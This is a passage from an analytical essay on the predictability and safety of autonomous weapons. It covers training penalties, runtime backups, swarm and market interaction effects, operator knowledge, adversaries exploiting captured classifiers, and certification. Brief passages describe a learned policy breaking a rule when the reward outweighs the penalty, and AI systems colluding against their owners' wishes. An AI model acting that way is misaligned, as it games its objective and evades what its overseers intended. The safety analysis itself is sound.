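These proofs assume that the aircraft behaves like its mathematical model. If damage reduces the drone's pull-up acceleration from 20 to 15 metres per second squared, a takeover at 550 metres no longer works when the drone is descending at 100 metres per second. The drone loses 333 metres and descends to 217 metres, well below its limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement because testing and verification before deployment leave gaps, including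 uncertain perception. But a backup meant to avoid people also depends on perception, and it may use the same kind of classifier that misjudges unfamiliar objects.

The backup must also have a safe action available. An aircraft at altitude can usually return to level flight, but a munition in a steep dive 50 metres above a town may be unable to pull up, and turning away from the vehicle could bring it down on a house.

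### Penalties in training

Developers can also subtract reward for dangerous behaviour, so that the controller learns to avoid it. Lockheed's policies lost reward when the aircraft sank towards 1,300 feet, which left a margin above the contest's minimum of 1,000. Pope and colleagues then tested 13 versions of the complete controller in 300 fights each. These versions lost 30 of the 3,900 fights by dropping below the minimum altitude. The version they entered in the final lost none of its 300 fights that way.

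A penalty lowers the reward for an action without forbidding it. If breaking a rule loses 2 points but gains 3, the policy with the highest reward breaks the rule. A penalty of 100 would change that, but might also produce a controller that stays so far from the ground that it can't do its job. In either case, the controller learns to avoid the danger only in situations similar to those it met in training.

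Penalties are therefore most useful together with a backup. A controller that rarely approaches a limit rarely triggers an abrupt takeover, and the backup can handle many of the cases that training missed.

### A written planner that searches for its own route

Deep Blue's programmers wrote most of its method for evaluating positions by hand, but its moves still surprised them because it searched through more possibilities than a person could consider.

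A hand-written route planner can be surprising for the same reason. Suppose it divides a map into a grid and has to move a drone 20 squares north and 20 squares east. There are about 138 billion routes without detours. The planner scores each route by its length in kilometres, plus 5 points for each kilometre within range of an enemy radar, and chooses the lowest score. It might send the drone along a valley directly over a village because the hills block the radar there, and the programmer may never have considered the village, despite having written every line of the software.

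But she can find the reason quickly. The planner's figures might show that the valley route received 46 penalty points and the next best 48. If she adds 10 points for flying over a village and runs the planner again on the same map, she can see exactly what changes. With a learned controller, she would have to add a penalty and retrain it, and the retraining might change its behaviour in places that have nothing to do with villages.

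A planner can also produce the complete route before launch, so the operator can reject it or send it to the friendly Patriot battery. A learned policy that reacts to each new state does not produce a route in advance, though its developers can simulate some likely ones. The planner loses much of this advantage if it keeps changing the route in flight to avoid moving radars. A very large search is also hard to follow, even afterwards. Deep Blue, for example, could examine about 200 million chess positions a second.

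Replacing the learned controller with an equally capable planner would therefore leave much of the uncertainty about the aircraft's next move. Engineers could more easily explain a surprising route and correct the rule behind it, but a pilot flying alongside would still need both aircraft to keep a minimum separation.

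## Effects that arise when autonomous systems interact

Keeping two aircraft a minimum distance apart prevents collisions, but machines can also affect each other from afar through radar pulses, radio messages or their appearance. For example, the automatic decoy transmits when the radar-rule munition arrives. Such interactions can occur between the parts of a single weapon, the drones in a swarm, or the weapons of opposing armies.

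These cases differ most in who can test the interactions beforehand. A manufacturer has every part of its weapon and can run them together for months. An army can test its own swarm, though perhaps not at full size. Opposing armies do not test their weapons against each other, so those weapons first interact in a crisis or a battle.

### The parts of one weapon

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He meant systems that are complex, so that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies this argument to autonomous weapons.

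Perrow's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one.

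Each of these faults was ordinary, and somebody checking that part alone could have found it, but the combination was much harder to test for. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five, and the accident at Three Mile Island combined at least five faults. Large programs make the problem worse. Scharre reports that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced coding errors to 0.1 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would still contain about 2,000 errors.

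UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adds that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one creates new interactions and may encourage people to take more risks. Suppose the image-classifier munition carries a detector that cancels a dive if the object below is unfamiliar, and a backup controller that keeps it above 300 metres except during an attack. Each passes its own tests. Then the detector cancels a dive at 200 metres. The munition is now below its limit and no longer attacking, so the backup controller orders a hard pull-up, which takes it into a block of flats beyond the target.

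Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because any activity with some risk of an accident is likely to produce one if repeated often enough. If one mission in 100,000 ends in an accident, for example, the chance of at least one accident in 100,000 missions is 63 per cent. His argument is more useful for explaining why accident rates are hard to estimate. Scharre notes that designers often cannot estimate them accurately because the accidents come from combinations they did not anticipate. Perrow's opponents, known as high reliability theorists, point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few accidents for such hazardous work. UNIDIR questions whether the carriers' methods would work for autonomous weapons, since they depend on crews who constantly look out for small failures, and an autonomous weapon may have nobody watching it.

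### How local rules shape a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by reacting to each other, without a central controller deciding every move. Each drone follows local rules, which use only what it senses nearby or receives from its neighbours. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that isn't written into any of these rules. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock convincingly with three local rules: each bird avoided crowding its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and steered towards their centre.

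The same mechanism can produce patterns that nobody wants. Suppose drones fly in a long line and each overreacts slightly, swerving 1.1 times as far as the drone ahead. If the leader swerves 1 metre, the third follower swerves 1.3 metres, the twentieth 6.7 and the fiftieth 117. A test with four drones would look fine. If each drone swerved only 0.9 times as far as the one ahead, the fiftieth follower would move about half a centimetre.

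Local rules can also spread a targeting mistake. Suppose 20 drones pass a combine harvester, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a radar vehicle. On average, 0.4 drones dive on it. If every drone also joins any attack a neighbour has started, one mistake makes all 20 dive. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 per cent, so the average rises to 6.6 drones, although the classifier's accuracy has not changed. Two Patriot batteries reinforced each other's mistake in a similar way before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

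Emergent behaviour can be predictable. An engineer who has the drones' rules can simulate 50 drones flying in a line and see the line break up before anyone builds them. The behaviour surprises people who test only one drone or a few and assume that a large group will behave the same way.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

Opponents' systems are harder to simulate because each side knows only its own rules. Two booksellers demonstrated this harmlessly in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes a search for a new copy of an out-of-print book on fruit-fly development that turned up two on Amazon, each priced at over a million dollars.

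Eisen watched the listings and worked out how the sellers' software set prices. About once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

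A full round multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

so they doubled every ln 2 / ln 1.268 ≈ 2.9 rounds. At that rate, a book takes about 51 rounds to go from $135 to $23.7 million. Neither rule would have done this alone. If profnath had kept its price at $100, bordeebook's would have stayed at $127. Prices rose because the product of the two factors was greater than 1, and nobody can tell that from either factor separately.

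Anyone who knew both factors could predict the spiral almost exactly. The first price Eisen saw was $1,730,045.91, from the cheaper seller. Applying the two factors in turn from there gives $3,536,674 for bordeebook's copy two rounds later, and he saw it listed at $3,536,675.57. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed.

Two armies could fall into the same pattern. Suppose army A's software keeps 0.9 times as many drones on patrol near a disputed border as army B, while army B's software keeps 1.3 times as many as army A. Each round of adjustments would multiply the size of both patrols by 1.17, so ten drones would become a hundred in about 15 rounds. Diplomats would have about two weeks to notice if each round took a day, but only about 15 minutes if each took a minute. Unlike the booksellers' prices, the patrols would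 eventually stop growing because the armies would run out of drones.

### The flash crash of May 2010

A more serious case occurred in financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the joint report by the two federal market regulators.

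At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them on. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program following a 9 per cent rule sells 900 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even if no new buyer has appeared.

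By 2.45 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with each other. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell 1.7 per cent. The exchange's software then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The fund company took 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. It had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

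People still disagree about what caused the crash. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". According to Scharre, American prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was partly to blame for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way as on the three previous days. If so, the crash is a good example of an interaction effect, because the traders' programs had not changed, but a seller and a nervous market made the same behaviour harmful.

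The comparison with weapons holds for feedback and speed but fails in other ways. Scharre's main objection is that regulators can stop trading in a market, whereas nobody has the authority to pause a war. The exchanges also cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Buyers had a reason to return once prices had fallen far enough, whereas losing a ship gives a state a reason to shoot back. Other differences make weapons safer. A trading program can act thousands of times a minute, while a loitering munition can strike only once, and moving drones to a border takes longer than sending an order to an exchange.

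### RAND's wargame on machines and deterrence

No war has yet started through the interaction of autonomous systems, so researchers have had to study the possibility with wargames. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous systems. RAND wanted to find out whether making decisions at machine speed would cause the conflict to escalate just as fast.

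Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in the game. Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, and Japan lost an unmanned cargo ship. China also shot down unmanned submarine-hunting aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at both their fleets and declared victory when they withdrew.

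RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The published moves seem to support a different explanation at least as well, since none of them obviously depended on the systems' speed. The Americans misread a decision that a machine had made, and China may have thought that sinking unmanned craft carried little risk. Japan and the United States then decided that they would tolerate no more.

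The game is also limited evidence for either explanation. RAND calls the study exploratory, and other players might have made other choices. The systems were imaginary, so the game shows how people expected such machines to behave. In 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, a stronger design because it can help separate the effect of AI from the habits of particular players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with AI players about a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and argues that nobody yet knows the source of AI escalation.

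### What learning adds

The booksellers, the fund company and the imaginary border patrols all used simple written rules, so replacing learned software with equally accurate rules would not eliminate interaction effects, though it would make some easier to predict.

One reason is that outsiders can often work out a simple rule. Eisen identified both sellers' factors from a few days of prices. An army that captures a radar-rule munition can read its frequency limits and check whether its own decoys or radars would set it off. If it captures the image-classifier version, it can test pictures on the network but cannot tell by inspecting the network which of its vehicles the munition would strike. The advantage of written rules is smaller when no munition has been captured, since armies keep their rules secret too.

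Learned systems can also adapt to each other. Suppose a munition learns to dive on vehicles with hot engines. The enemy cools its radar vehicles and heats its decoys, so the munition's developers retrain it to prefer cold vehicles, and the enemy switches back. Neither side's behaviour settles, so a test against this month's decoys may be misleading next month. Soldiers have always adapted to each other, but software that learned during a battle could go through this cycle before anyone tested its new behaviour. Frozen networks adapt only when developers retrain them, which gives people a chance to test each version.

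Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), sort failures among AI systems by the systems' goals. Systems with the same goal may miscoordinate, like drones that copy each other's mistakes. Systems with different goals may come into conflict, like the two border patrols. Some may also collude, cooperating in ways their owners did not want. Collusion is a more obvious worry for pricing software than for weapons, since opposing weapons gain little from cooperating. The survey covers AI in general and does not measure how often weapons would fail in these ways.

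Drones that learn from each other's results could also spread an error through a swarm. If the software counts one drone's dive on a decoy as a hit, the others may learn to dive on decoys too. A test of a single drone would miss this, just as a test of four drones would miss the swerve at the end of the line. Munitions that ignore each other and have frozen classifiers could not pick up errors this way.

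### When every copy makes the same mistake

In a correlated failure, several systems fail together for the same reason. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions near a new type of farm machine, and each munition has a 2 per cent chance of diving on one.

| How the mistakes are related | Average number of wrong dives | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each munition errs independently | 2 | About 1 in 30,000 |
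| Either all err or none do | 2 | 1 in 50 |

These cases can have the same average error rate, but they are very different for anyone living nearby. Real munitions would fall somewhere in between, because copies of one network see the machine from different angles.

Copies of a program are identical, which Scharre considers an important difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers. People make idiosyncratic mistakes, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. Shared training can reduce this difference by giving people shared habits, such as the Patriot crews' trust in their computers, but it does not make soldiers identical.

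Copies of hand-written software also fail together. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, their computer systems shut down. Correlated failure is therefore not unique to machine learning, but learning makes the shared mistake harder to find beforehand, because nobody can look through the weights for a line that mishandles dates or farm machines.

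An army could reduce the danger by using several different networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and the classifiers often disagreed about unusual pictures. If munitions ran different networks, some might therefore hold fire where others dived. Buying from different manufacturers might add more variety, although networks trained on the same footage could still share some mistakes. The army would also have several sets of weaknesses to track.

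### Simulation, circuit breakers, distance and agreements

Simulation works best when one side knows all the rules. It would have exposed the overreacting drones and probably the clash between the munition's two safety devices. It is much less useful against an opponent whose software the developers have not seen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2018), an American digital-rights organisation, warned that interactions between deployed military systems would be "impossible to model". That is too strong for a swarm with known rules, but close to the truth for two secret systems that keep changing. Developers can still simulate many invented opponents, which may reveal some dangerous reactions but cannot rule out others when the system meets the real opponent.

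A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when events move too fast, as the five-second halt did in 2010. An army can sometimes install one without the other side's help. If army B's software cannot send more than 30 drones without an officer's approval, the patrols stop growing at 30 and 27, whatever rule army A has written. But pauses can also interact. During the flash crash, many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too far. Some firms then stayed out of the market, which left fewer buyers and pushed some share prices down further. Similarly, if every gun in a fleet held fire after the same strange radar reading, the fleet would have no defence.

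A person can also interrupt a chain of automated responses if there is time. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more, and reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. A program would have followed its rules, so its programmers would have had to anticipate such reflections for it to reject the warning.

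Keeping systems apart in space and time reduces the number of interactions. An army might forbid two kinds of autonomous weapon to operate in the same area at once, or launch its 100 munitions in groups of ten and check the results of each group before sending the next. A shared mistake would then cause at most ten wrong dives before anyone could stop the launches. Scharre similarly recommends that armies consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do before someone intervenes. A faulty Harpy can hit only one wrong target, while a reusable drone could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. These limits reduce some of the surprise and mass that make such weapons attractive, and they don't stop an enemy from sending its own drones into the area.

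Opponents can also agree on rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. States could similarly agree to keep armed autonomous drones several kilometres from foreign ships. Each side could check the distance on radar without either revealing its software, whereas a promise to keep a person in control would be very hard to verify from outside.

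Communication helps less when neither side trusts the other. Moscow had a hotline to Washington in 1983, but Scharre points out that the Americans would hardly have admitted to a real attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government that is confident its submarines would survive can wait an hour to find out whether a warning is false, while one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a stronger reason to let software respond.

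## Who can predict the weapon: designers, testers, operators, commanders and adversaries

Opposing armies cannot read each other's software, but people in the same army also differ in what they can foresee. Different things may surprise the engineer who trained the image classifier, the officer who orders the launch and the farmer under the flight path. Calling the munition predictable is incomplete without specifying who can predict it, what they can predict, what information they have and how far ahead they can predict it.

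An engineer with the card listing the munition's radar rules can say years in advance which signals will trigger a dive, but not when the munition will encounter one. A technician with a copy of the image classifier's network needs the actual picture before they can say how the network will classify it.

Sometimes a prediction comes too late to be useful. Suppose an operator has a video link and her screen shows the network's score. The munition dives once the score has stayed above 0.95 for three seconds, so she has three seconds' warning. If she needs five seconds to decide and cancel, she can foresee the dive but not prevent it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR report (Puscas, 2022), lists predictability as a requirement for control, along with the ability to monitor the system and to influence it.

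### What each person knows about a flight over snow

Suppose the army is about to launch the image-classifier munition over snowy farmland.

The designer knows the network's structure and the hundred thousand training photographs, of which perhaps two hundred show snow. She can predict that the munition will make more mistakes over snow than over desert, but she has never seen the search area. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* gives a hypothetical example of what she might miss. An autonomous weapon fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house it has classified as a snipers' nest and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought there would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for snipers, but nobody had programmed the weapon to account for it.

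The tester has records of 1,000 test dives. Of the 900 over dry ground, 18 went wrong (2 per cent), compared with 20 of the 100 over snow (20 per cent). She can predict roughly how many dives will go wrong in either condition, but not which ones. Unless she knows where the army is sending the munition, she can't tell which rate applies.

The operator can see the snow, and she has watched the area for weeks and knows that a farmer keeps a combine harvester behind his barn. But if nobody has shown her the two error rates, she has no reason to think that snow matters.

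The commander reads in a one-line summary that 96 per cent of test dives were correct. The figure is accurate (962 of 1,000), but it leads her to expect about four wrong dives in a hundred, when anyone who knew both the tester's figures and the weather would expect twenty.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that senior commanders may decide to deploy an opaque system with only a general understanding of what it can do, while officers in the unit can consider which of their people know it best. It also argues that almost no user will fully understand both the technology and the field in which she uses it. A commander who is very unsure how a system works should by default not use it. If she has no better option and understands it a little, she should set tighter limits on the area and time in which it operates.

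But commanders do not normally foresee everything their subordinates will do. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a leader explains an operation's purpose and acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that as robots become more autonomous, people shift from controlling them to commanding them in a similar way.

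Mission command works well with people because they can share the commander's understanding of the problem. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a radar before a convoy passes can call off the attack if the convoy turns back. A munition that relies on an image classifier would still attack, because the classifier receives only pictures. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. With a munition, the commander has to anticipate more of these changes herself and account for them in the limits she sets before launch.

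### Workload, displays and trust

The tester's figures would help the operator, but she also has to use them under pressure. Puscas describes a standard account of situation awareness with three stages: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Stress, workload, frequent task switching and a poor display can all interfere with this process. An operator who can predict what one munition will do may be unable to do so for eight, even with the same knowledge of the network.

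In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas partly blames the crew's excessive trust in the ship's combat system, and partly an overly complex display that gave them the impression the airliner was descending towards them. It was actually climbing, and the ship's computers had recorded this correctly, so the crew had the information to correct their prediction but did not take it in.

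Simplifying the display only partly solves the problem. Many specialists in how people work with complex systems believe that a simple display hides complexity without reducing it. For example, a green light marked "target confirmed" is easier to read than a score of 0.96 with a warning about snow, but it gives the operator less information for judging whether the dive will be a mistake.

Experience helps, but operators learn little about failures they rarely see. If 2 per cent of a munition's dives are wrong, an operator who watches 50 of them has a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of never seeing a mistake. If developers reduce the error rate to 0.2 per cent, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Puscas describes the same difficulty with automation generally, where operators become less likely to notice a problem and take over in time as the automation becomes more reliable.

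Training can give operators experience of these failures before a mission. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares operators to the handlers of military dogs, who learn from long familiarity when a dog is likely to misbehave. Wood recommends that operators attend an AI system's training, try to trick the system, and later help investigate its failures. An operator of the image classifier could then see dozens of wrong dives in simulation. She might learn faster than a dog handler, because every copy of a frozen network responds identically to the same picture.

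Wood's case rests on an analogy with dogs, which is weaker for a munition that flies out of sight. A handler can see that a dog is frightened, but Wood acknowledges that AI systems fail for other reasons, such as bad training data or electronic warfare, and an operator may see no sign of these.

Familiarity can also make people confident without making them accurate. Wood notes that pet owners who trust their animals are not necessarily good at predicting what the animals will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) studies confidence separately from accuracy, defining perceived predictability as how far users feel able to predict a system. In the study, 20 online workers described what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without prompting.

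An army could check whether its operators' confidence is justified by showing each of them 100 recorded approaches, stopping each recording just before the network's decision, and asking whether the munition will dive. An operator who feels sure every time but is right only 60 times needs more training or tighter limits on what she may launch.

### What gets lost between the designer and the operator

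The commander did not get the error rate for snow because somebody averaged it with another. Other information is lost when people with different training hand a system to one another.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, study integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures. They write about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but autonomous weapons also need integrators, for example to connect a munition's network to the operator's screen and explain the display to the operator. Müller and colleagues rated developers, integrators and users in ten areas. They rated users weak in three: understanding the system's outputs, using them appropriately, and knowing what problem the system is trying to solve. They rated developers strong in the corresponding technical areas but weak in five others,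 including judging whether to supply the system at all and planning for emergencies. They based the ratings on their experience of advising technical experts, so the ratings suggest where to look for gaps but don't measure them.

Integrators can bridge these gaps only if others listen to them. Some are outside consultants working for generals or ministers, who can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues warn that this may discourage the consultants from raising problems. Users also reject information. In American trials of military planning software, reported in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer options.

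An expert told Puscas that engineers often emphasise where a system works best and find it difficult to be open about its weaknesses. Even when testers report a weakness, the crew may never learn of it, as happened with the Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft.

Secrecy makes the weapon even harder for an army to predict. The manufacturer may refuse to share its training photographs because a competitor could use them to copy the product. The army then cannot find out that only two hundred of them show snow. An army that buys the munition from abroad may receive even less information. Wood argues that buying a trained AI system is like buying a trained dog, because the new owner has not learned the signs that it is about to make a mistake. A poorer army may also lack the engineers to retest the munition itself.

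The army may have its own reasons for secrecy. If the enemy learned that the munition makes ten times as many mistakes over snow, it might wait for snow before moving its radars. Classifying the figure could prevent that, but could also keep it from an operator who lacks clearance.

A one-page summary could easily prevent some of these losses by listing the error rate in each condition, the conditions nobody has tested and the worst known mistakes. An operator could act on an entry such as "20 per cent wrong over snow" without seeing the training photographs. Browne and Bailey similarly want readiness assessments for military AI systems to cover whether users understand the systems' limitations.

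### When the enemy predicts better than the user

An army wants to be able to predict what its weapons will do while keeping the enemy from predicting it. If a weapon follows a written rule, the army can often do both by keeping the rule secret. An enemy that captures the rule can predict the weapon's dives as well as the army's own engineers can, but no better.

With a learned model, the enemy may become better than the user at predicting the failures that matter to the enemy. If the enemy captures a munition that uses an image classifier and extracts the network, it has the same weights as the user. The user wants to know about every serious mistake the network might make, but the enemy needs to find only one that it can rely on, such as a type of netting that makes the network ignore a radar vehicle.

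Suppose the network has five such weaknesses, and the user and the enemy each have an independent one in five chance of finding any given weakness through testing. The enemy has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one, while the user has only about a 0.03 per cent chance (0.2^5) of finding all five. For any one weakness, the chance that the enemy finds it and the user misses it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. The chance that this happens with at least one of the five is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 per cent.

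The enemy also chooses what the camera will see. It knows which vehicles it will deploy next month and how it will disguise them, while the user has to guess. The enemy may be unable to predict most of the munition's behaviour, such as what it will do above a village full of tractors, but it only has to predict that the munition will ignore one particular lorry.

In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, mainly by luring it into a kind of position that it misjudged. KataGo had played millions of games against itself in training without correcting this weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo's users could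 be confident that it would beat almost anyone, but they could not have foreseen these defeats from its record.

The enemy may not need the exact model, because errors often transfer between models. Wang and colleagues' program also beat some other leading Go programs without further training, though far less often. In image recognition, many of Szegedy and colleagues' altered pictures caused errors in more than one network, and D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers shared many ordinary mistakes. An enemy could learn something about a munition's errors from a similar network trained on similar photographs.

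An enemy that used a similar model to predict whether a disguise would fool the weapon still could not be certain. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers often disagreed about unusual pictures, and a disguise that works on a computer may fail on a real vehicle in changing light. The enemy would be risking its radar crews on an untested prediction.

Once the enemy has the munition, secrecy about its weaknesses may do more harm than good. If the enemy has worked out that the network fails over snow, classifying that weakness hides it only from the army's own operators. Retraining the network may make what the enemy has learned out of date, but it also does the same to some of the operators' experience. The army would do better to attack its own model before fielding it, fix what it can and tell its operators about the weaknesses that remain.

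An enemy can also predict the people who use a system. Müller and colleagues recount how American codebreakers in 1942 suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" meant Midway. To test this, they broadcast a false message that the island was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Similarly, if a crew always launches its munitions into the same square at dawn, the enemy can keep its radars out of that square without knowing anything about the software.

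### What civilians have to guess

Civilians have the most to lose from a wrong guess and usually the least information. They may not know that a munition is overhead, let alone what kind of target it is set to detect.

Some target profiles would be easy to explain to civilians. People can avoid a fenced minefield. If the army announced that its munitions attack certain radar signals, the owner of a civilian weather radar could switch it off. A similar warning would not help the farmer with the combine harvester, because the army itself may not know that the network can mistake the harvester for a radar vehicle. The workers at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have had little reason to suspect that a drone's developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks.

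Civilians might learn from earlier strikes what the weapon attacks. After three attacks on white vans, people may stop driving them, but by then several civilians may be dead, and the survivors may have drawn the wrong conclusion, since the trigger could have been the ladders on the roofs. Others may stop driving altogether, which keeps them from work and hospitals.

Replacing the classifier with a written rule would help civilians only if somebody told them the rule. Armies have a strong reason to keep it secret, because a rule that helps a farmer avoid attack would also help an enemy radar crew. Announcing where and when the munitions will operate reveals less about how to fool them, though it still warns the enemy. Such an announcement also protects civilians from mistakes that nobody has foreseen, if they can leave the area.

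### Whether certification can replace foresight

People rely on many things whose behaviour they cannot predict in detail. An airline passenger trusts the autopilot because experts have certified it. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without a settled explanation of how it relieves pain, because they had good evidence that it was safe and effective at the right dose. One could argue that an operator likewise does not need to predict what a munition will do if competent testers have certified it.

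This objection holds for explanations and individual outputs. An operator does not need to know what in a picture raises the network's score, any more than a doctor needs to know how each molecule will act. Requiring the operator to predict every dive would also rule out weapons that do less harm than the alternatives.

But a certificate covers only specified conditions, and the user has to check whether they hold. A doctor has to find out whether a patient is among those who, according to the label, should not take a medicine. A pilot has to check the weather if the aircraft is certified to fly in only some icing conditions. The same goes for autonomous systems, because their predictability depends on the environment and the task as well as on the design, as the ICRC noted in 2019.

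Suppose the testers certify the image-classifier munition for dry ground, where 2 per cent of dives are wrong, but not for snow, where 20 per cent are. The army plans 100 missions of one dive each, 30 of them over snow. If the operators ignore the certificate's conditions, they can expect 1.4 wrong dives over dry ground and 6 over snow, an error rate of 7.4 per cent. If they check the conditions and cancel 27 of the 30 snowy missions, they can expect 2 wrong dives in the remaining 73, or 2.7 per cent. The certificate and the network are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the operators' checks.

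An operator can easily check for snow, but may be unable to tell whether the enemy has fitted new netting since yesterday, or whether a farm has bought a machine that was not in the tests. The certificate may also omit conditions that nobody knew mattered. If the network has learned to recognise the gravel of the test range along with the vehicles, an operator who sends the weapon over grass will not learn of the problem from a certificate that lists only weather and daylight.

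*Meaningful human command* (2023) describes Australia's process for military systems, which includes verifying the software, measuring its reliability and identifying its limitations, as well as training and legal review. The paper says commanders should know when a system's reading is likely to be untrustworthy, but concedes that this can be very difficult to know in advance. The best certificate would therefore list conditions for a user to check on the day, and rule out a launch if she cannot check them.

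Certification is also easier for medicines because doctors report side effects after approval, and regulators can then add a warning to the label. A loitering munition destroys itself and often its target, perhaps far behind enemy lines. Unless it transmits its last pictures, the army may count a mistaken strike on a harvester as a success and not revise the certificate.

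## Stating a weapon's predictability as a probability

Testers can certify that at most 2 per cent of the image-classifier munition's dives over dry ground will be wrong, without knowing which ones. An engineer with the radar-rule card can make a stronger claim, because she can name a signal that will trigger a dive.

The testers' figure depends on which objects the munition meets and how often. Because its network is frozen, the only source of chance is which pictures the camera takes. Suppose a network mistakes one model of combine harvester for a radar vehicle and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate equals these harvesters' share of the objects it meets, which might be 2 per cent across a district and 30 per cent around a dealer's yard.

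The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told the CCW's member states that nothing except a law of physics is absolutely predictable. There are "only degrees of predictability", which a probability can in theory express. On this view the engineer's claim is also a matter of degree, since ice may cover the antenna or a control surface may jam. That seems right, but measuring the probability is harder than agreeing that it exists.

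### Circular error and dud rates

Armies have long described munitions by rates. The circular error probable is the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half of a weapon's rounds land. If rounds scatter evenly in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the share landing farther away than a distance r is

(1/2)^((r / circular error)²).

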